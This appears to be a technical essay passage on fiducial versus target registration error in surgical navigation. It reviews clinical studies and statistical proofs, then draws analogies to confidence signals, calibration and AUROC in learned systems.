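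| Accuracy on the display | Measured distance from the planned path (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 0.9 ± 0.4 mm |
| 1.0 mm | 1.2 ± 0.5 mm |
| 1.5 mm | 1.1 ± 0.7 mm |
| 2.0 mm | 1.7 ± 0.6 mm |
| 2.5 mm | 1.2 ± 0.5 mm |

The neurosurgeons at this hospital accept a registration when the display shows an error of 2.0 mm or less. They would therefore have accepted the least accurate registration in the table and rejected one that was half a millimeter more accurate.

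The researchers reported a rank correlation (Spearman) of 0.304 between the displayed and measured figures (p < 0.01). That suggests a weak relationship, but the procedure implies only one registration for each displayed value, or five in all. The 765 readings measure those five registrations thoroughly but provide almost no information about how much a second registration at 0.5 mm would differ from the first. The rank correlation across the five averages is higher, at 0.67, but with five observations only a perfect rank correlation reaches the usual 5% significance level.

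A real relationship would not contradict the independence proof, which applies to matched points. Longer tracing may also have produced the low readings, and it could have improved the alignment itself. The measured distances leave out error along the planned path, so they understate the full error at the tip.

### Error in different parts of the head

The holes in that phantom were close to the traced surface. Furuse, Ikeda and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of surgical position and registration methods on clinical accuracy*, measured the error farther away. They put adhesive markers on the forehead, behind each ear and on the back of the head in 55 patients, most of whom were having brain tumors removed. A surgeon first registered the StealthStation by tracing the forehead and the root of the nose. The team then scanned the patient on the operating table, and the system registered itself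 from the new CT. After each registration, the team measured how far each marker's position in the scan was from its position on the patient. The table gives median errors for the 13 patients who lay on their backs and the 11 who lay face down.

| Marker | On the back, traced | On the back, new CT | Face down, traced | Face down, new CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 3–4 mm | 3–4 mm | 8.1 mm | 5.7 mm |
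| Right side | 8.7 mm | 4.3 mm | 13.9 mm | 4.5 mm |
| Back of the head | 9.6 mm | 7.6 mm | 9.2 mm | 3.9 mm |

For patients lying on their backs, the traced registration was off by 3 to 4 mm at the forehead and by almost 10 mm at the back of the head. A small rotation error would produce this pattern.

Distance can't be the whole explanation. Registration from the new CT doesn't depend on tracing the face, but it was also off by 7.6 mm at the back of the head in these patients. They were lying on the marker there, which probably made it hard to reach and pressed the skin out of place. When patients lay face down, the same method was most accurate at the back of the head. In that position, the traced registration was least accurate behind the ears, and Furuse and colleagues attribute the large errors there to skin that shifts when the patient is turned.

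They did not report FRE, so we can't calculate a correlation from their data. But a display that shows one number for the whole head can't accurately represent both a 3 mm error at the forehead and a 9 mm error at the back.

### Recent studies that report both errors

Few clinical studies publish FRE and TRE for each patient. *Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking* (Olthof, Venix and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 13 keyhole operations on liver tumors. The surgeon used a tracked ultrasound probe or pointer to locate three to six landmarks near the tumor, mostly points where blood vessels branch. The target was the center of the tumor, which the team located separately with ultrasound. Here are the errors for the 13 patients in millimeters, in order of FRE.

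| FRE | 2.5 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 11.4 | 12.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **TRE** | 1.8 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 9.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 10.3 | 2.6 | 12.8 | 1.0 | 10.3 |

The patient with the second-worst fit, 11.4 mm, had the smallest error at the tumor, 1.0 mm. The patient with the second-best fit had an error of 8.2 mm. In 47 of the 78 pairs these 13 patients form, the patient with the lower FRE also had the lower TRE, compared with 39 expected by chance. That is about 0.61 on the same scale as AUROC.

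The ordinary correlation is 0.35, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to 0.76, and it drops to 0.16 without the one patient whose FRE was 2.5 mm. The number and layout of the landmarks also varied, and a liver changes shape in ways that a skull does not. A weak positive correlation here would therefore not be surprising even if FRE did not help predict error for a fixed setup.

In *Real-time surgical navigation for intraoperative lymph node localization*, Hiep, Heerink and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between FRE and TRE at 39 lymph nodes in 20 patients. The navigation system registered each patient from ultrasound images of the pelvic bones, and the surgeon pointed at each node with a tracked instrument. The result is weakened by how little FRE varied (1.0 ± 0.2 mm), which made any correlation hard to detect. The researchers also counted the error as zero whenever the instrument pointed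 inside the node's outline in the 3D model, which removed the differences among the most accurate cases. They published no correlation coefficient, so a modest relationship remains possible.

Human operators can also introduce errors that FRE doesn't reflect. In *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, ten operators marked the same five fiducials by hand in CT scans of an artificial spine, producing 150 registrations. FRE averaged 0.68 mm and TRE averaged 1.57 mm. Random error that produced the same FRE would give a TRE of only about 0.5 mm near the center of the markers.

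The likely explanation is that many operators clicked near the top of each marker instead of its center, and the alignment absorbs an offset that all the markers share. The published scatter implies that the average chosen position was 1.3 to 1.5 mm from the center the software detected. The targets were on the same frame as the fiducials, so the error at a real vertebra could be larger. The study handled repeated measurements more carefully than the StealthStation test did, because its confidence intervals treated the ten operators as the independent observations.

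### Whether the displayed figure changes what people do

In the simulations by Thompson and colleagues, FRE also had no significant relationship with TRE in the run with a common offset. These registrations overlap, like the scenarios from the twelve patients, because the program computes a new alignment each time the user adds a marker. A user who places ten markers for one target therefore produces eight registrations with the same noise level and many of the same markers.

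They also used a game to test whether an error figure helps someone plan a treatment. The player registered a scan with up to six markers, then chose a safety margin and destroyed a simulated target, as a surgeon might destroy a tumor with heat. Destroying the whole target earned 1,000 points, and leaving any of it earned none. In either case, the player lost ten points for each percentage point of surrounding tissue destroyed. The best margin was exactly the TRE, so a player who knew the TRE could enter it as the margin.

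Each player treated 20 targets. For the first four, the game showed the actual TRE. For the other 16, it showed one of four figures that a surgeon could have in a real operation: the actual FRE, the expected FRE, the expected TRE or the expected FLE. Each figure appeared four times, in random order.

Players scored highest when they knew the actual TRE, even though they played those rounds first, with the least practice. When they saw only the expected FLE, they left part of the target untreated more often and scored lower overall. None of the differences was statistically significant. There were 100 treatments at 20 per player, so only five people played. Thompson and colleagues estimated that they would need 15 more people to confirm the advantage of knowing the actual TRE and 30 more to confirm the result on FLE.

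The game was too small to show whether seeing FRE helps or harms players. It could not confirm a benefit even from showing the actual TRE, which gives the player the right answer, so it had little chance of detecting a difference between less useful error figures. Every round also showed an error figure, so a larger version would need rounds without one to test whether players do better with FRE than with nothing.

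## What the fit figure can still detect, and what navigation uses instead

Several of the patient studies found a weak positive correlation between FRE and TRE. Differences in noise level between patients, surgeons and machines can produce such a correlation even if FRE and TRE are uncorrelated at any given noise level.

### How pooling creates a correlation

Fitzpatrick demonstrates this with simulated registrations at four noise levels (FLE of 2, 4, 6 and 8). At each level, the plot of TRE against FRE is a shapeless cloud. On the same axes, the noisier clouds sit higher and further right, so the four together look like a rising trend. Fitzpatrick suggests this may be why people believe FRE predicts TRE.

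For the 100 mm square of four markers and the target 150 mm below it, pooling equal numbers of registrations at those four noise levels gives a correlation of about 0.52 between FRE and TRE, although the correlation within each level is zero. A more modest mixture, with FLE at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 mm, gives about 0.15. Pooling alone could therefore produce about the same correlation as the 0.19 found in the twelve brain-surgery patients, whose landmarks varied in quality. Mixing registrations with different numbers of markers lowers the correlation, because extra markers raise FRE and lower TRE.

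A pooled correlation between FRE and TRE is informative when the noise level is unknown, because a high FRE suggests a high FLE, which means a high TRE on average. Once FLE is known, the day's FRE adds no information about TRE.

Even for the first person, one reading is a poor estimate of the noise. With four markers, the estimate of FLE² rests on only the six error components that remain as residuals. For normally distributed errors, its relative standard deviation is

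$$\frac{\mathrm{SD}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{FLE}^2}\bigr)}{\mathrm{FLE}^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N-6}}$$

which is 58% for four markers. It is 82% for three markers, 41% for six and still 19% for twenty. With four markers, an FRE of 0.71 mm has a 90% confidence interval for FLE that runs from 0.69 to 1.92 mm. The surgeon can't tell from that reading whether the noise is normal or nearly double.

### Why a large reading matters more than a small one

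Fitzpatrick compares FRE to "a sentinel watching for trouble." A very large FRE is a sign that the guidance system is broken or a marker has moved, and the surgeon should not trust the system until someone finds the cause. An unusually small FRE, like a normal one, means only that the system appears to be working.

This asymmetry arises from pooling sound and faulty registrations, which have very different noise levels. Suppose one registration in a hundred has a fault that raises FLE at all four markers from 1 mm to 4 mm. Without a fault, FRE exceeds 1.5 mm only about once in 7,000 registrations, so a reading that high raises the chance of a fault from 1% to more than 98%. A typical reading of 0.71 mm lowers the chance to about 1 in 24,000, and an unusually low reading of 0.37 mm lowers it to about 1 in 190,000. Both risks are negligible, so the surgeon has no practical reason to be bolder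 after the lower reading.

The warning is less dependable when only one marker moves, because FRE depends on the direction of the movement. Suppose one corner marker of the 100 mm square moves 5 mm between the scan and the operation, and there are no random errors. If it slides outward in the plane of the square, FRE is 2.2 mm and the target 150 mm below is off by 1.25 mm. If it lifts out of the plane, FRE is 1.25 mm but the target is off by 5.4 mm, because the computer tilts the scan to follow the marker. Both FRE values would stand out against the normal range of 0.37 to 1.02 mm, but the more dangerous movement produces the smaller one. A 2 mm lift displaces the target by 2.2 mm and would usually go unnoticed, because it raises the typical FRE from 0.71 to 0.87 mm, which is still within the normal range.

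To recognize a large reading, staff need to know what is normal for the same setup. Radiotherapy suits this approach because patients return for many sessions with the same implanted markers. Ung and Wee (2011), in *Fiducial registration error as a statistical process control metric in image-guidance radiotherapy*, applied control charts, a method from manufacturing, to the records of 34 prostate cancer patients. They plotted each patient's FRE against limits calculated from that patient's first few readings. Using more than five readings to set the limits hardly changed the number of charts that went out of control.

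Fifteen charts went out of control, and uncorrected rotations contributed to the misfit in five of them. Ung and Wee also linked out-of-control charts to possible changes in the treatment process. This is a reasonable use of FRE because a change in the reading prompts staff to look for a cause, and nobody has to treat the reading as the error at the tumor. But the study looked back at old records, so it can't show how many harmful errors the charts would have prevented.

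### Systematic error

A control chart can't detect an error that leaves the fit's residuals unchanged, such as the constant offset $b$ from a badly calibrated pointer. The alignment absorbs the offset by changing the translation from $t$ to $t+b$, so $b$ cancels out of every residual. At the target, the offset adds to the random error and raises the mean-square TRE by $\lVert b\rVert^2$. With a 2 mm offset, the typical TRE at the deep target rises from 1.32 to 2.40 mm, while FRE stays at 0.71 mm.

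Repeating the registration doesn't help if the offset stays the same, because the offset is missing from every FRE. An average over a thousand registrations would underestimate FLE just as much.

A pointer offset can also be hard to find with the same pointer. If the surgeon touches a known landmark with the pointer at the angle used during registration, the reading contains the same offset as the registration. The offsets cancel, so the crosshairs appear in the right place. The error appears when the surgeon tilts the pointer or picks up a different instrument.

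Skin is another source of systematic error. Before opening the skull, surgeons pin the head in a frame, which can displace markers on the scalp. Mitsui, Fujii and colleagues (2011), in *Skin shift and its effect on navigation accuracy in image-guided neurosurgery*, call this "skin shift." To the extent that the scalp moves as a unit, the alignment moves with it but the brain does not. Only the uneven part of the movement, where the skin stretches or bunches up, can increase the misfit.

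Shamir and Joskowicz (2009), in *Worst-case analysis of target localization errors in fiducial-based rigid body registration*, studied biases that vary with position and direction. They proved that, in the worst case, TRE is independent of both FRE and the estimate from Fitzpatrick's formula, for any target and any number or layout of markers. The formula offers no protection against such biases because it has no term for bias, though a worst-case proof doesn't show how often they occur in surgery.

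### Dropping the worst-fitting marker

Some systems flag a marker that the surgeon could drop to improve the fit. Fitzpatrick says the StealthStation labels the marker with the largest residual "Marginal" and adds an asterisk, and considers this a hint that the surgeon might want to drop it. In a simulation of 1,000 registrations, dropping the worst-fitting marker lowered the mean FRE but raised the mean TRE.

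In 2015 Fitzpatrick described the belief that dropping this marker helps as refuted by every simulation but not yet proven false. When all the markers have equal, normally distributed errors, the independence result leads to a short first-order proof. Let $a$ be the alignment error with all the markers and $r$ the residuals. Dropping a marker changes the alignment by an amount $g(r)$ that depends only on the residuals, as does the choice of which marker to drop. Since $a$ is independent of $r$ and averages zero, the cross term vanishes, and the mean-square error at the target is

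$$E\lVert D(a+g(r))\rVert^2=E\lVert Da\rVert^2+E\lVert D\,g(r)\rVert^2$$

The second term can't be negative. The change to the alignment is added noise, so on average it can't reduce the error at the target, whatever rule the surgeon uses to pick the marker.

For the 100 mm square, going from four markers to three raises the typical TRE at the deep target from 1.32 to about 1.85 mm, but the typical FRE falls from 0.71 mm to less than 0.58 mm. A surgeon watching the monitor would see the fit improve by at least 18% while the error at the target grew by 40%.

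The proof doesn't cover a marker that has moved, because its error is no longer like the others. Removing that marker would help, but the residuals may not show which one it is. In the example where one marker lifts by 5 mm, the least-squares fit spreads the misfit evenly, so all four residuals are 1.25 mm. Small random errors then decide which marker has the largest residual, and the system flags the right one about one time in four. If the surgeon drops a neighboring marker instead, the error at the target rises from 5.4 to 7.9 mm, and if the surgeon drops the opposite marker, it rises to 10.6 mm. In both cases the remaining three markers fit perfectly, apart from random error, because three points always lie in a plane and the computer can tilt the scan to match it.

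Locating the markers again is safer than deleting a bad measurement, because a new measurement adds information about where the marker is. Fitzpatrick shows a phantom with four markers, one of them badly located. The predicted error is below a millimeter only in a small region, which becomes much larger after someone locates the bad marker again.

### Predicting the typical error

The two formulas imply that engineers can make better use of FRE by averaging its square over many registrations to estimate FLE, then using that estimate to predict the typical TRE. Fitzpatrick tells them to set up the system as they would for an operation and repeat the registration many times. With four markers, fifty independent registrations provide 300 residual components, compared with six from a single registration. This reduces the relative standard deviation of the FLE² estimate from 58% to 8%, so FLE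 itself is known to within about 4%.

With markers implanted in bone, the error depends mostly on how precisely people and machines can locate the markers and very little on the patient. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* therefore argues that measurements on phantoms or previous patients should predict accuracy in new patients. West and Fitzpatrick (2000), in *Point-based rigid registration*, tested the theory on head images from 86 patients with markers implanted in the skull. The predicted and observed errors had visibly different distributions, but an ROC analysis showed that the predictions separated larger errors from smaller ones well.

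That is better than the correlation of 0.37 in the twelve brain-surgery patients, probably because implanted markers have small and similar localization errors. The formula is least trustworthy where the surgeon relies on skin and anatomy. Even under ideal conditions, it gives the same prediction for every patient with the same layout, target and noise level.

A surgeon can act on that prediction before the operation. West, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *Fiducial point placement and the accuracy of point-based, rigid body registration*, applied the theory to screws placed in the pedicles, the narrow bridges of bone at the back of each vertebra. For a surgeon who registers the spine using the tips of the vertebra's bony projections, they estimated that the screw must be about 4 mm narrower than the pedicle to minimize the chance of breaking through the bone. Because this margin comes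 from the expected error, a good fit during the operation doesn't justify a thicker screw.

The four placement rules that Barnett summarized come from the same paper, and they don't all take the same effort to follow. Widening the square from 100 to 150 mm lowers the typical TRE at the deep target from 1.32 to 0.96 mm, almost as much as doubling the number of markers does. Anatomy limits how far a surgeon can follow the rules, since markers on the head can't surround a target near the base of the skull. Good placement also doesn't remove a common offset.

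### Checking landmarks and displaying uncertainty

Surgeons routinely touch a landmark with the pointer to check the alignment. If the landmark was left out of the fit, this check can tell them something about the error in the current operation, but how much depends on where the landmark is. Suppose the surgeon locates it with the same 1 mm error as the markers. If the landmark is in the middle of the 100 mm square, its sideways error has a correlation of only 0.14 with the sideways error at the target 150 mm below, because most of the target's error comes from tilt, which hardly moves the middle of the square. If the landmark is level with the square and 100 mm from its center, tilt causes an up-and-down error there, which has a correlation of 0.63 with the target's sideways error in the direction of the landmark. A check near the markers can therefore show very little error when the error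 at the deep target is large, and a landmark far to the side is more informative even though it is no closer to the target.

Another approach is to display the predicted error where the surgeon is working. *Visual display for surgical targeting* (Regodić, Bárdosi and colleagues, 2021) describes a display that can appear in the eyepieces of a surgical microscope. It uses Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick's method to draw ellipses around the instrument tip and the target, each showing the region that should contain the sideways error 95% of the time. Fourteen participants, eight with clinical experience, found hidden targets in Lego models more accurately with this display than with ordinary cross-sections of the scan.

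The display also had new cues for direction and depth, so the comparison can't show how much the ellipses contributed. Regodić and colleagues checked the registrations by eye with a probe and did not measure TRE, so we don't know whether the ellipses contained the true error as often as they should.

Acherki, Nigay and colleagues (2026), in *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance*, tested the display of uncertainty more directly, although the uncertainty came from tracking the instrument, not from registration. Twenty-four people without surgical training and then four surgeons performed a drilling task with the uncertainty drawn as a cone, a circle, a gauge or a color. Showing uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24%, increased the time taken by 76% and made participants trust the system more. The greater trust is welcome only if the displayed uncertainty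 is right, and an undetected offset would make it too small.

Surgeons seem to want uncertainty shown near the instrument. In *Optimizing registration uncertainty visualization*, six clinicians and three computer scientists tried different displays in a game about removing a tumor. The surgeons preferred displays that emphasized uncertainty close to the probe and liked explicit figures in millimeters. These are the preferences of a very small group, and FRE is so persuasive because it is also a figure in millimeters.

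### A consistency measure that correlates with TRE

Datteri and Dawant (2012), in *Estimation and Reduction of Target Registration Error*, looked for a measure that works the way surgeons expect FRE to. Their method starts with many versions of the same marker layout, each with different localization errors.

1. Register every version to every other. Thirty versions give 435 registrations.
2. Take three versions, A, B and C, and apply the three registrations that link them to a target point, one after another. If the registrations were perfect, the point would return to where it started. The distance by which it misses is the error of that circuit. Thirty versions form 4,060 such circuits.
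3. Assume that each circuit's error is the product of three unknown numbers, one for each registration. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and least squares then gives a score $\varepsilon$ for every registration.

Datteri and Dawant tested the score on the layout from Fitzpatrick's 2009 simulation. The correlation with TRE was 0.61 for $\varepsilon$ and −0.001 for FRE. Choosing the version with the lowest $\varepsilon$ reduced TRE by 0.13 mm from an average of about 0.7 mm, while choosing by lowest FRE brought no improvement.

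Circuits can fail to reveal registration errors. On the straight rail from earlier, a point carried around a circuit returns exactly to its start even when every registration is wrong. Each registration is off by the difference between the average errors of two versions, and around a circuit those differences always add up to zero. In three dimensions they cancel only to first order. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Rigid point registration circuits*, found that an older formula for estimating TRE from circuits greatly underestimates it, for this reason or a closely related one. True TRE grows with the square root of the circuit error, not in proportion to it. Even the corrected formula was less reliable than the one from 1998. Datteri and Dawant got their correlation only when they applied the registrations in a particular order, and they could not explain why it vanished in another.

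A bigger problem is where the thirty versions come from. In the simulation, one version had the exact marker positions and the other 29 were scattered at random around them, so a version that disagreed with the rest was likely to be far from the true positions. For real operations, Datteri and Dawant propose that the surgeon locate the markers once and a computer create the other versions by adding random noise. Those versions would be scattered around the surgeon's measurement, including any error in it, and the noise would add no information about where the markers really are. The correlation of 0.61 is therefore unlikely to carry over to that procedure. Having the surgeon locate the markers 29 times would add that information, but averaging those measurements would cut their random error by a factor of 5.4, a far larger gain than picking the version with the best score.

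## Which parts of the argument carry over to learned systems

The independence of FRE and TRE is a special case of a result about least-squares fitting in general. In ordinary linear regression,

$$y = X\theta + \varepsilon$$

where each row of $X$ holds the inputs for one observation, $y$ holds the outputs, $\theta$ the unknown coefficients, and $\varepsilon$ independent Gaussian noise with the same variance throughout. The least-squares estimate and its residuals are

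$$\hat\theta = \theta + X^{+}\varepsilon,\qquad r = (I-XX^{+})\,\varepsilon$$

These are the registration equations with $X$ in place of $C$, so for given inputs the estimated coefficients and the residuals are independent. The fitted model's error on new cases depends on how far $\hat\theta$ is from $\theta$. At a given noise level, the residuals don't help predict that error.

The result even covers cross-validation, a popular way of testing models on data they have not seen. An analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits the model to nine of them, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until every part has been used for testing. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves that in this linear setting the resulting error estimate is independent of the true error of the final model, which the analyst fits to all the data. If someone adds the same linear function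 of the inputs to every output, the fitted models' predictions shift by the same amount as the outputs, so the test errors stay the same, just as FRE stays the same when the patient's head moves. The estimate can therefore depend only on the residuals.

Cross-validation is still about right on average. In an example with 90 observations and ten inputs, *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) reports an average estimate of 0.859 and an average true error of 0.851. But cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to similar data sets. Bates and colleagues point out that an analyst who wants the error of one particular model could just as well use the estimate from a different data set with the same inputs.

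The same holds, to first order, for a surgeon who leaves out each fiducial in turn and averages the errors. Each test checks a slightly different alignment from the one the surgeon will use. A landmark that is never used in the fit is more informative because its discrepancy includes the error of the actual alignment. Likewise, testing any finished model on enough fresh cases gives an estimate of its average error.

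### How a trained model differs from a registration

The parts of a navigation system have rough counterparts in a learned system.

| Surgical navigation | Learned system |
|---|---|
| Fiducials | Training data, and visible checks such as tests that a coding agent can run |
| FRE | Training loss (the error that training minimizes), or the share of visible checks that fail |
| Target | The case in use |
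| TRE | The error in that case |
| Noise level of the setup | Difficulty of the task |

Visible checks are like fiducials only if the system adjusts its work to pass them. If a coding agent rewrites a program until twenty tests pass, those tests are part of the fit. Tests that it runs only once, after finishing the program, are closer to landmarks left out of the fit.

Training loss is a poor match for FRE in one respect. A navigation system computes a new alignment for every patient, so each patient has a different FRE. A developer trains a model once and then uses it on millions of cases, all with the same training loss, so users can't tell from the loss which answers to check.

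The theorem also doesn't apply to most learned systems. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, and many have more parameters than training examples. A registration with four markers leaves six of the twelve error components as residuals, while a network that fits its training data perfectly has no residuals.

The most important difference is that a model's confidence is a learned estimate of whether its answer is right, not a residual, and it can depend on the question. Most people would expect to know the capital of France but not the population of a French village in 1910, and a model can learn to make a similar distinction from graded answers.

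So no theorem establishes whether a model's confidence is informative. Its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.5 or below to 1, and the only way to find out is to compare the model's confidence with outcomes.

### Shared errors and distant checks

A pointer with a constant offset seems accurate when the surgeon uses that same pointer to check it against a landmark. A model that assesses its own answer can have the same problem. If it has learned the wrong dose for a drug, it may give that dose in its answer and then accept it when asked to check.

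Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. Half of the errors are random slips, and its self-check catches 90% of those. The other half come from false beliefs that also affect the check, so it catches none of them. One round of checking removes 45 errors. Further rounds can remove at most the five remaining slips, so at least 50 errors remain. The checks keep agreeing, which makes the remaining answers look more reliable than they are.

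The remedy is an assessor whose errors have different causes from the system's own. *Dynamic-Weight Fusion of 3D Pose Guidance and Image-Based Visual Servoing* (Sun, Li and colleagues, September 2026) describes a robot that aligns a peg with a hole by matching points in three dimensions. A small residual in that match does not rule out errors in depth measurement or camera calibration, so the robot relies relatively more on a separate signal from the flat image as it approaches the hole.

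Checks can also be too far from the case in use. The TRE formula has a close relative in regression. If an analyst fits a straight line to $N$ points, the variance of the line's error at a distance $d$ from their center is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{d^2}{f^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $f$ is the root-mean-square distance of the points from their center. At five times that distance, the typical error is about five times as large as at the center, although the residuals are the same. The formula also assumes that the true relationship stays straight beyond the data. If it bends, the error can be much larger. Users of a language model face a harder version of this problem, because there is no agreed way to measure how far a new question is from those on which someone tested the model.

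Even landmarks left out of the fit can mislead if they are in the wrong place. *Do Public Datasets Assure Unbiased Comparisons for Registration Evaluation?* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from brain surgery in which all the landmarks lay in two clusters along a sulcus, a groove in the brain's surface. Of the two registration methods compared, one matched the sulcus perfectly and got the better landmark score, but the other was more useful to surgeons because it aligned the edge of the tumor more accurately.

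### Pooling easy and hard tasks

The argument about pooling carries over most directly. Pooling registrations with different noise levels makes fiducial registration error (FRE) look as if it predicts target registration error (TRE), and pooling tasks of different difficulty can make a model's confidence look as if it predicts the model's error.

Suppose a model attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It succeeds at 90% of the easy tasks and always reports a confidence of 0.9 on them. It succeeds at 10% of the hard tasks and always reports 0.7. This gives 100 successes and 100 failures, which form 10,000 pairs of one success and one failure.

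| Success | Failure | Pairs | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | The success |
| Easy task | Easy task | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie |
| Hard task | Hard task | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie |
| Hard task | Easy task | 10 × 10 = 100 | The failure |

With ties counted as half, the AUROC is (8,100 + 450 + 450) / 10,000 = 0.90. Within each group every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The pooled figure is high because only 18% of the pairs compare tasks from the same group. The model's confidence distinguishes the two kinds of task, but within either kind it doesn't indicate which tasks the model got right.

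This ability still helps someone who has a mix of easy and hard tasks. If they accept the 100 results with a confidence of 0.9 and check the rest, they miss ten errors. If they accepted a random half instead, they would miss about 50. But an "easy" or "hard" label would work just as well, and a user with only hard tasks would see a confidence of 0.7 every time.

The pooled AUROC also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If 90% of the tasks are hard, it falls from 0.90 to 0.74, even though the model behaves the same on each kind of task. A high AUROC on a benchmark with a wide range of difficulty may therefore drop in a job where the tasks are closer in difficulty.

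The model in this example is also overconfident. Its confidence is 0.7 on tasks where it succeeds 10% of the time, which gives it an ECE of 0.30. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.1 lowers the ECE to zero but leaves the pooled AUROC at 0.90 and the AUROC within each group at 0.5. A model can therefore have perfect calibration and a high pooled AUROC and still be unable to pick out its failures among similar tasks.

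### Three tests for a confidence signal

This leads to three separate questions about any confidence signal.

1. **Is its level right?** This is calibration, which ECE measures. For an error in millimeters, the equivalent is whether the true error falls inside the stated range as often as it should. The level matters most to someone who sees only a single answer.
2. **Does it rank cases across a mixed set?** The AUROC over all cases answers this. It matters to someone deciding which items in a varied pile to check.
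3. **Does it rank cases of like difficulty?** Here the researcher counts only pairs from the same difficulty group. It matters to someone who already knows how hard the task is, much as a surgeon knows the usual noise level of a familiar setup.

In the twelve brain-surgery patients, FRE was about right on level but ranked the mixed scenarios weakly. In theory, it fails the third test.

Ranking among cases of similar difficulty is the hardest to test, because the researcher has to measure difficulty without using the outcome that the confidence is supposed to predict. Difficulty could be measured by how long a person needs for the task or how often other models succeed at it. Broad difficulty groups still mix easier and harder tasks, so an AUROC slightly above 0.5 within a group may still reflect differences in difficulty. Comparing repeated attempts at the same task avoids this problem, but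 it requires tasks at which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

### Uncertainty in learned image registration

Learned image registration is a good first case for these tests because its error is also a distance inside a patient. A rigid alignment can't account for a brain that sags during surgery or a liver that changes shape. Deformable registration gives each point its own displacement, and a neural network can estimate all the displacements at once from two images.

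The true displacements are usually unknown during training. *A survey on deep learning in medical image registration* (2023) explains that developers may therefore train the network to warp one image so that it looks like the other. This training optimizes a kind of fit. Inside a patch of uniform tissue, the network can move a point several millimeters without changing how well the images match.

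Some uncertainty measures also describe the fit. *From Registration Uncertainty to Segmentation Uncertainty* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about the displacement from "appearance uncertainty," the squared difference in brightness between the warped image and the one it should match. A surgeon working near an artery needs to know the uncertainty about the displacement, which can be high even when appearance uncertainty is low. *Misdirected Registration Uncertainty* (2017) gives an example of a point that could have moved to several places, but whose brightness is nearly certain because those places look alike.

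#### Error at landmarks

The most direct test compares uncertainty with error at landmarks. Luo, Frisken and colleagues (2019) did this in a pilot study, *Are Registration Uncertainty and Error Monotonically Associated?*, using 23 sets of ultrasound scans taken before and during the removal of patients' brain tumors. They used a Gaussian process, a statistical form of interpolation, rather than a neural network. From points that software has matched in both scans, it estimates the displacement everywhere else, with a standard deviation for each estimate. They then measured the error at landmarks that the interpolation had not used.

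Within each pair of scans, Luo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. It averaged 0.29 for landmarks that people had marked and 0.40 for landmarks that software had found. If the values were roughly normally distributed, the landmark with the higher uncertainty also had the larger error in about 60% and 64% of landmark pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They concluded that the correlation may not be good enough for use in practice.

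The formula for the uncertainty helps explain the result. The method estimates displacements $\mu_*$ with covariance $\Sigma_*$ from the known displacements $D$:

$$\mu_* = K_*^{T}K^{-1}D,\qquad \Sigma_* = K_{**}-K_*^{T}K^{-1}K_*$$

The $K$ matrices depend only on where the points are and on a fixed rule for how quickly similarity decreases with distance. The measured displacements $D$ affect the estimate but not its uncertainty, which is low near matched points and high far from them. Fitzpatrick's TRE formula is similar in this respect.

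This uncertainty can therefore rank places within one brain. But if the matched points were in the same positions in every patient, the uncertainty at a given target would also be the same in every patient, so it could not identify those with unusually large error there.

#### Registration networks

A network's uncertainty can depend on the images themselves. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Pretrained Medical Image Registration Models via Transformation Equivariance*, Tian, Hu and Iglesias (2025) estimate uncertainty for networks that have already been trained. They move or distort one image slightly, register it again, and undo the known change, repeating this 50 times. A perfectly consistent network would place each point in the same spot every time, so they use the scatter in each point's position as the uncertainty.

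The study tested one network, uniGradICON, on brain, abdominal and heart scans. It warped images with known transformations and had the network recover the transformations, so the true error was known. Some transformations were simulated, and others came from a conventional algorithm that had aligned two real scans. Uncertainty correlated moderately to strongly with error, though less so for the heart. In one brain scan, the ordinary correlation was 0.71 to 0.78 for three of the four types of transformation and 0.43 for large simulated deformations. The rank correlation was only about 0.5 for all four, which suggests that a few points with very large errors raised the ordinary correlation.

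These results are better than those from the ultrasound landmarks, but the task was easier. Each pair consisted of an image and a warped copy of it, so every point had an exact match. In surgery, the second scan may come from another machine, and some of the tissue may be gone. Tian and colleagues also looked at six pairs of brain scans from before and after treatment for a tumor, for which no true displacements were available. The uncertainty was visibly higher around the tumor in five pairs but not in the sixth, whose two scans looked very similar.

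They also worked out when the method should fail. Let $\epsilon$ be the error at a point in one of the repeated registrations and $\bar\epsilon$ its average over all of them. When the repeated changes are simple shifts,

$$E\lVert\epsilon\rVert^2 = \lVert\bar\epsilon\rVert^2 + E\lVert\epsilon-\bar\epsilon\rVert^2$$

The uncertainty measures only the last term. If a network always places a point 5 mm too far to the left, with a scatter of 1 mm, its uncertainty is 1 mm and its typical error is 5.1 mm. Tian and colleagues describe such a network as "more wrong than uncertain." They saw this pattern with SynthMorph, a network for local deformations in the brain. When the whole image had shifted, its errors were large and its uncertainty no longer tracked them well. The network wasn't intended for images that had moved as a whole, so this is also an example of distribution shift.

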